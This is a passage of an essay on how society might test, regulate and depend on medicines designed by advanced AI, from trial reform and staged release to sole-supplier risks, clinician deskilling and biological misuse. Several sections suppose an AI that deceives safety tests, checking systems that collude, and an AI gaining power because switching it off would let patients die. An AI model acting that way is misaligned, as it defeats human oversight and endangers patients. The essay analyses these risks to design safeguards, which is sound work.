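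Amodei is much stricter about AI itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his proposal that governments should be able to stop the release of AI models that fail safety tests. He wants outside experts to test powerful models for several dangers, including loss of human control. For medicine and other uses of AI, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss important risks. This division makes sense if the safety tests work, but if a deceptive model passed them, its drugs would face weaker checks than drugs do today. Faster approval would also benefit Amodei's company, though it would benefit patients too if the drugs were good.

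Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that regulators should identify the uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and drop the study if something quicker would resolve it. For a close copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons may already settle nearly everything, so another trial of its benefits may add little. They would still insist on a trial for an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tried in people, even if the AI predicted with high confidence that the drug would work.

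Epstein and Niazi expect companies to press for smaller trials, or sometimes none. They want regulators to see the training data and known failures of any AI model used as evidence. Companies would have to check such a model against what happened to real patients, because agreement with another model is weak evidence. Epstein and Niazi also want monitoring to continue after approval.

Teslo's answer is more and earlier human testing. Transformer points out that Amodei wants less demanding trials, whereas Teslo wants many more early trials, partly to supply the human data that AI lacks. She would bring Australia's lighter rules for early trials to the United States, but the FDA could still inspect and stop trials, and would step in for high-risk treatments such as new kinds of gene therapy. Many of the most ambitious AI-designed treatments would probably be in that group.

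The FDA has started with a less controversial change. In April 2026 it began tracking results in real time from two cancer drug trials, one run by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* reports that Marty Makary of the FDA questioned whether new drugs need to take 10 to 12 years. Watching results as they arrive could save months of paperwork and waiting without reducing the number of patients or how long doctors follow them.

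### Which safeguards would help

Independent replication works best against honest mistakes and biased companies. A second team can make its own supply of the drug, recruit different patients and analyse the data without the AI's help. This would expose a false report, but not a harm that starts after both trials end. Replication is also easier for pills than for treatments made of living cells. Chemists can check that a pill contains the right molecule and nothing else, but they can't check a living cell nearly as completely, so they could more easily miss an error or a hidden change.

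Staged release limits the number of people harmed. Suppose a drug has harmed none of *n* people, and doctors then give it to ten times as many. By the rule of three, the rate of harm is probably below 3/*n*, so the drug is unlikely to harm many more than 30 people in the new group (10*n* × 3/*n*), however large *n* is. Starting from 3,000 people, it would take six such expansions to reach a billion, or 12 years if doctors waited two years before each.

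This would give some protection against a deceptive designer. If a drug did its damage eight years after treatment, the first 3,000 patients would fall ill when about 3.3 million people had taken it, rather than a billion. The protection would fail if the harm struck everybody at the same moment. Some people who might have been saved would also die during the 12-year wait, though doctors could reduce these deaths by treating the sickest patients first.

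If a treatment is reversible, people can stop or undo it when they notice a problem in time. Patients can stop taking a daily pill, but doctors can't easily undo a change to the genes in billions of cells. The eye treatment ER-100 falls between the two, because doctors can switch its genes off but can't remove them from the patient's cells. Switching them off wouldn't necessarily repair any damage already done. If a treatment affected people's judgement, they might not want to stop, so somebody who wasn't taking it should monitor them too.

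Explanations can help people predict harms that appear years after treatment, which are the hardest for trials to find. People born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and they seem otherwise healthy. This gave scientists good reason to think that a drug blocking the PCSK9 protein would be safe to take for decades, although nobody had yet taken one for that long. An AI's explanation would be most valuable if it led to predictions like this, which people could check without the AI.

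An explanation that sounds convincing is not enough reason to trust a cure. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscles beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. A deceptive AI could presumably invent an explanation at least as persuasive as the surgeons' was. But banning every unexplained treatment would have kept lithium from patients who needed it.

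A BMJ blog discusses a proposal to have a second algorithm look for a medical justification for an AI's advice. Doctors could then treat a bad justification as a warning. The blog's objection is that medical knowledge has gaps, so the best treatment may have no good justification yet.

Checking systems also need to be independent of each other. If two systems each miss 10% of dangerous drugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both, but if half of each system's misses come from the same gap in the data, about 5% will. Some overlap is likely, because different companies often train their models on much the same scientific literature. Two capable systems might also cooperate instead of checking each other. A program that only predicts toxicity would be less likely to do that, but it could detect only the kinds of harm for which chemists already have data.

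## Who would control the cures, and who would depend on them

A daily pill is easy to stop taking, but a patient who needs it to stay alive depends on someone continuing to make it. Unlike a one-time cure, which leaves her independent of its maker, a maintenance treatment gives the maker power over her for as long as she needs it.

Patients depend on a drug's manufacturer for longer when the drug controls a disease than when it cures it. Someone with hepatitis C usually takes antiviral pills for eight to 12 weeks, after which the virus is gone and she no longer needs the manufacturer. Someone with HIV takes pills for life, because the virus normally returns within weeks if she stops. If only one company makes her pills, it can raise the price, and she has to pay or fall ill.

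A supplier of maintenance treatment can also harm far more people by stopping than a supplier of a one-time cure can. Suppose 100,000 people a year develop a disease. If the only supplier of a one-time cure shut down, 100,000 people would go untreated in the first year. If the treatment were instead a daily pill that patients took for 30 years, and its only supplier shut down, three million people (100,000 × 30) would lose it at once.

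The supplier's power also depends on how soon patients would suffer without the treatment. People with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin. A treatment for ageing might give its supplier a weaker hold. If a woman lost a treatment that had kept her risk of death low, and her body then aged at the usual rate, that risk would take about eight years to double, so she would have a long time to find another supplier. She would be in more danger if the treatment had only delayed damage that then built up rapidly once it stopped. Something similar happens with the osteoporosis drug denosumab. People who stop taking it lose bone quickly, and some then break several vertebrae.

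The supplier of a one-time cure has power over patients only until they are cured, but before then a dying patient will accept almost any terms. A country may need the supplier for as long as the disease exists, because new people fall ill every year.

### If there were only one source

A company that was the only source of a cure could charge nearly as much as people were able to pay. It could also go bankrupt, or stop making a cure that earned too little. Some companies have put pressure on governments by threatening not to sell medicines in their countries. In 2007, after Thailand authorised copies of Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there.

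Governments can cap a company's prices or override its patents, but no higher authority could restrain a state that was the only source of a cure. Such a state might serve its own citizens first, as India did in 2021 when it halted most exports of Covid vaccines during a severe wave at home. It might demand political support from other countries, or deny treatment to its critics. It might also be wrong about the science. In the early 2000s President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

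If an AI system were the only source of a treatment, the usual legal remedies would fail. A court can order a company to hand over its recipe, and a government can seize a factory, but neither helps if no person can follow the recipe or run the factory. The AI wouldn't have to deceive anyone to gain power this way, because switching it off would mean letting patients die. This power depends less on who invented a treatment than on who can make it. An AI that had designed a pill ordinary chemists could make would not have that power, even if nobody understood why the pill worked.

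### The Argus II implant

Some blind people have already lost the support of the only company that could maintain their sight. The Argus II retinal implant used 60 electrodes to give people with retinitis pigmentosa a crude view of light and dark. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013, and more than 350 people received one. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that one patient could see the stripes of a pedestrian crossing again.

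In July 2019 the maker, Second Sight, told users by letter that it would stop producing the implant but that its support for them would not change. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling the users. Some found out when they had a medical problem and nobody at the company answered the phone, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022).

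The company still had a few spare glasses and video processors, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Even a working implant caused difficulties. When Ross Doerr's doctor wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether the scan was safe with an Argus II. He told Science Friday that disabled people learn that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

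Greed explains little of this. Powell and Zhou report that investors and public funders put nearly $300 million into Second Sight over two decades, while the implant brought in about $32 million. With 350 patients, that is about $860,000 spent and $91,000 earned per patient. The company had hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years, but surgery and rehabilitation added about $350,000 to the cost of a $150,000 device, and few surgeons knew how to implant it.

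Second Sight merged in 2022 with a company that makes drug implants. Its old business, now called Cortigent, had seven employees in December 2024, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 Cortigent's owner agreed to merge it with ClearOne, a conferencing company that had already sold its products and most of its other assets. The deal should raise $10 million to $15 million, but Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, doubts that this will pay for a full trial of Cortigent's brain implant for blind people. PRIMA, the newer retinal implant, came from Pixium Vision, a French company that nearly merged with Second Sight in 2021, but it now belongs to Science Corporation.

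Volunteers in trials can lose a device even when its maker is financially sound. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that American patients whose severe depression improves with an experimental implant may be unable to keep it running. Ethics boards don't always require a plan for care after the trial, and insurers can refuse to pay because the use is experimental. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer recalls the shock of a paralysed participant who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton after long training. Another calls such cases a grey area because researchers repeatedly warn volunteers that they may not benefit.

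### A hepatitis C cure at $1,000 a pill

The American company Gilead began selling sofosbuvir, the first of the highly effective hepatitis C drugs, in December 2013. It charged $84,000 for a 12-week course, or $1,000 a pill. Researchers estimated that a course cost between $68 and $136 to make. A US Senate investigation found that in 2014 Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, spent more than $1 billion on the drug but treated fewer than 2.4% of its members who had hepatitis C. Many states paid only for patients whose livers were already badly scarred.

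Gilead's power did not last. Its hepatitis C sales fell from $19.1 billion in 2015 to $3.7 billion in 2018, because rival drugs pushed prices down and cured patients no longer needed treatment. Some governments also found better ways to pay. In 2015 Australia agreed to pay a fixed sum of about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses as its doctors prescribed. A fixed sum lets a country treat everyone it can find without paying more, which is workable because each extra course costs very little to make.

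Poorer countries got the drug mainly through licences and local copies. In 2014 Gilead allowed several Indian manufacturers to sell it in 91 countries. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, first negotiated a price of $900 a course. Egyptian companies then made their own versions, and treatment cost about $45 per patient by the time the country screened almost 50 million people in 2018 and 2019.

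Gilead's licence excluded many middle-income countries, where patients could not afford the full price but governments seemed able to pay more. Malaysia, one of these countries, authorised copies without Gilead's consent in 2017. Cheap pills also don't help people who never learn they are infected. The World Health Organization estimates that by the end of 2022 only 36% of people with hepatitis C had been diagnosed and 20% had been treated.

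### HIV drugs and the people who pay for them

In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. At the time, 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would make cheaper medicines easier to import. They dropped the case that April after worldwide protests. Since 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation, has negotiated licences that let several manufacturers compete to make the same drug. By 2023 a year of better treatment cost less than $45.

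About 31.6 million people were taking HIV drugs at the end of 2024, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. This is the best precedent for wide access to an expensive treatment. But combination treatment was already saving lives in rich countries in 1996, and millions of Africans died before it reached them.

Competition between manufacturers meant that HIV patients no longer relied on one drug maker, but many still relied on one donor to pay for their treatment. In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, and HIV clinics in several African countries closed or cut their services, although the factories were still running and the pills were cheap. The government soon exempted much HIV treatment from the freeze. UNAIDS estimated that a lasting collapse of American-funded programmes could cause about four million extra deaths by 2029. Patients who need drugs for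 life will face this danger again whenever a donor cuts its funding, but anyone who received a one-time cure would no longer face it.

### When doctors work without the AI

Doctors can also come to depend on a supplier. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

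The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the help become less focused and motivated without it.

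Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and there is no record in the study of how long they spent looking. The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' earlier unaided rate. Chance could explain that gap, but if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one would expect their rate with AI to be at least as high as their earlier unaided rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

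The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably affect the result even after statistical adjustment. She adds that the doctors' detection rates were low by American standards, which set a target of 35%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

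By contrast, a Norwegian trial found that neither experienced nor less experienced doctors were significantly better or worse at finding polyps after a period with AI than before it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but it studied only six doctors.

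Both main studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error includes a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

A loss of unaided skill may be worth accepting if the AI is nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose unaided detection falls by six points and AI adds 8.1 to that lower level. Compared with detection before AI was introduced, doctors would then do 2.1 points better with it and six points worse without it, so patients would gain overall only if AI were available for more than about 74% of examinations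 (6 ÷ 8.1). A hospital with one supplier could lose the AI for every examination at once, after its doctors' unaided skill had declined.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society in a similar way, without any AI turning against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind. Organisations then have less reason to listen to people, and people have fewer ways to make them listen, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour.

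Today, a government that wanted to deny treatment to its opponents would need doctors, nurses and pharmacists to cooperate, and many would refuse. If machines diagnosed, prescribed and operated, the government would need almost nobody's cooperation. Governments and employers also pay for health care partly because they want healthy workers, so they would have less reason to keep people alive for centuries if AI did the work.

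Few pensioners work, but rich democracies spend a great deal on their health because they vote and their families care about them. So people can keep their influence after the economy stops needing them, as long as elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections also depend on officials, soldiers and journalists whom AI might replace.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for all assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress came in bursts or met resistance, people might have time to change course. The colonoscopy studies support only an early step in the argument, because the Polish doctors may have lost some skill but still decided whether to use the AI.

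### Why knowledge that cures can also harm

To heal the body, researchers have to learn what damages it. Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but people can also use it to find them. In 2022 researchers at an American company reported a test in which they set their drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and making such a substance is much harder than listing it. Vaccine designers and attackers could likewise both use knowledge of how a virus spreads.

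In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says biology is the area of AI misuse that worries him most. He thinks society has been safe partly because the few people able to cause a deadly epidemic have had careers and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill. An AI that guided someone through each step could give the skill to people with the motive. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. He believed that, without safeguards, models were approaching the point where someone with a science degree in another field could complete the whole process.

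Anthropic made these measurements itself, and a ratio doesn't show how large the danger is. A tripled risk would be alarming if the original chance was one in 100, but still very small if it was one in a million. Amodei thinks the best objection is that dangerous people might not want to use such weapons, or might lack the patience for months of work. But he would not rely on this, because one attacker would be enough.

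Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who has also been a senior FDA official, believes AI could make viruses more dangerous but doubts that a virus could kill everybody, because it would have to be deadlier, spread more easily, and keep both properties as it evolved. He points to Omicron, the Covid variant that spread faster than earlier ones but was less deadly. He also argues that solving a famous math problem wouldn't show that an AI could wipe people out or cure all cancer, because biology doesn't advance the way mathematics does.

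Prasad is probably right that killing everyone would be very hard, but viruses don't always become milder. For centuries, smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. His argument also doesn't address most of Amodei's concern, which is about attacks that kill millions. Prasad suspects that warnings of extinction also serve as advertising and could lead to regulation that helps large companies drive smaller rivals out of business, though he believes the people giving them are sincere.

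### One guardian or several

The danger of misuse is the main argument for letting only a few people or organizations control powerful medical AI. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block requests for help making weapons and watch for suspicious users. Anthropic's filters add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, according to Amodei, and he fears that competitors will drop theirs to save money. If a company lets anyone download its model, users can remove the filters. Defenders may not be able to counter the resulting misuse, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to develop and distribute a vaccine.

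Smallpox is a good precedent for restricting access. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept the virus. This didn't mean giving up the vaccine, because manufacturers make it from a different, much milder virus.

The opposing argument is that a single guardian would have power over who lives and who dies. A ruler who controlled rejuvenation could stay young while letting his opponents age, and refusing someone treatment attracts less attention than sending soldiers. Amodei shares this worry, and thinks governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power are probably a greater concern than lone attackers. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and AI might remove that limit.

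A dangerous technology can be misused if any one holder allows it, but patients lose their treatment only if every holder cuts them off. Suppose that each year, each holder has a 1% chance of allowing misuse and a 10% chance of cutting off patients. If the holders are independent, the combined chances are as follows.

| Number of holders | Misuse in a given year | All suppliers cut off patients |
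|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | almost none |
| 100 | 63% | almost none |

With these invented numbers, going from one holder to three removes nearly all the danger of a cut-off and adds two percentage points to the danger of misuse. Going from three to 100 makes misuse much more likely and gives almost no extra protection against a cut-off. Three companies in one country wouldn't be independent, though, because one government could give orders to all of them. And if a single misuse could kill millions, even two extra points might be too much.

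Society can often avoid this choice by setting different rules for the finished cure and the AI that designed it. A recipe for an arthritis pill is of little use to a terrorist, so dozens of factories could safely have it, while only a few closely watched organisations ran the system that could also design poisons. This is harder for some gene therapies, where a method for getting past the immune system might itself be dangerous.

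### Ways to reduce the dependence

Open licences have the best record. They work well for pills, which many chemists can copy, but help less with treatments made of living cells, because a competitor needs the maker's practical knowledge as well as permission. Licences should come early, since people with HIV waited years for licences covering their drugs. Governments could demand broad licences in return for public money or faster approval.

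Public factories can provide a second source of a treatment when companies won't. In 2007 Brazil overrode Merck's patent on the HIV drug efavirenz and bought Indian copies, which cut the price from about $1.60 to 45 cents a day. Brazil's own public laboratory did not deliver the drug until 2009, even though efavirenz is an ordinary pill. A government that waited for a crisis before learning to make a complicated treatment would probably be too late. Public factories in several countries would also be safer than one, because a state can misuse a monopoly just as a company can.

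Implants need a different remedy, because a legal duty to support patients is worth little once a company has no money. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg compares the Argus II with smart gadgets that stop working when their makers stop supporting them, and asks what companies owe people when a device has become part of their body. Regulators could make companies pay for future support before they sell their first implant. If a small team of engineers cost $2 million a year for 20 years, the cost per user would be about $114,000 with 350 users, which is more than Second Sight earned per patient, but only $2,000 with 20,000 users. A fund shared by all implant makers would therefore cost much less per user than a separate fund for each.

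It also helps patients if the company that makes their implant stays in business. Powell and Zhou recommend Onward Medical's approach of selling the skin-surface spinal stimulator from the Up-LIFT trial while testing an implanted version. This brings in money and builds relationships with clinics before anyone depends on an implant. Ethics boards could protect people in trials by refusing to approve a study until its organisers had arranged who would pay for a working implant afterwards.

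In design escrow, a company deposits its designs and software with an independent body, which releases them if the company stops supporting patients. For Doerr, a document about MRI safety might have been enough. Replacing a failed Argus II would have been much harder, because Second Sight had designed its own chip and electrodes, and few manufacturers would want to make them for 350 people. Escrow is also useless if the documents leave out something essential, like the leaking gasket that ruined experiments in Rodriques's laboratory. Before approving a treatment, a regulator could check that the deposited instructions are complete by having another team make the treatment from them.

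That check would matter most for a treatment from a superintelligence. If people could make it without the AI's help, they could switch the AI off and still treat patients. If they couldn't, every new patient on a maintenance treatment would make the AI harder to switch off. Governments might then limit the treatment to people who would otherwise soon die, until human teams had learned to make it. This would be painful for others who could benefit but would have to wait.

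Doctors may need more than occasional practice without AI to keep their skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction, and their unaided detection still fell. Longer periods without it might work better, if the Norwegian doctors kept their skills because they had stopped using it completely. But if AI finds adenomas in eight more patients out of every 100, a hospital that switches it off for 1,000 examinations will miss adenomas in about 80 more patients. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations and then checking what they missed. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves their skill with real patients.
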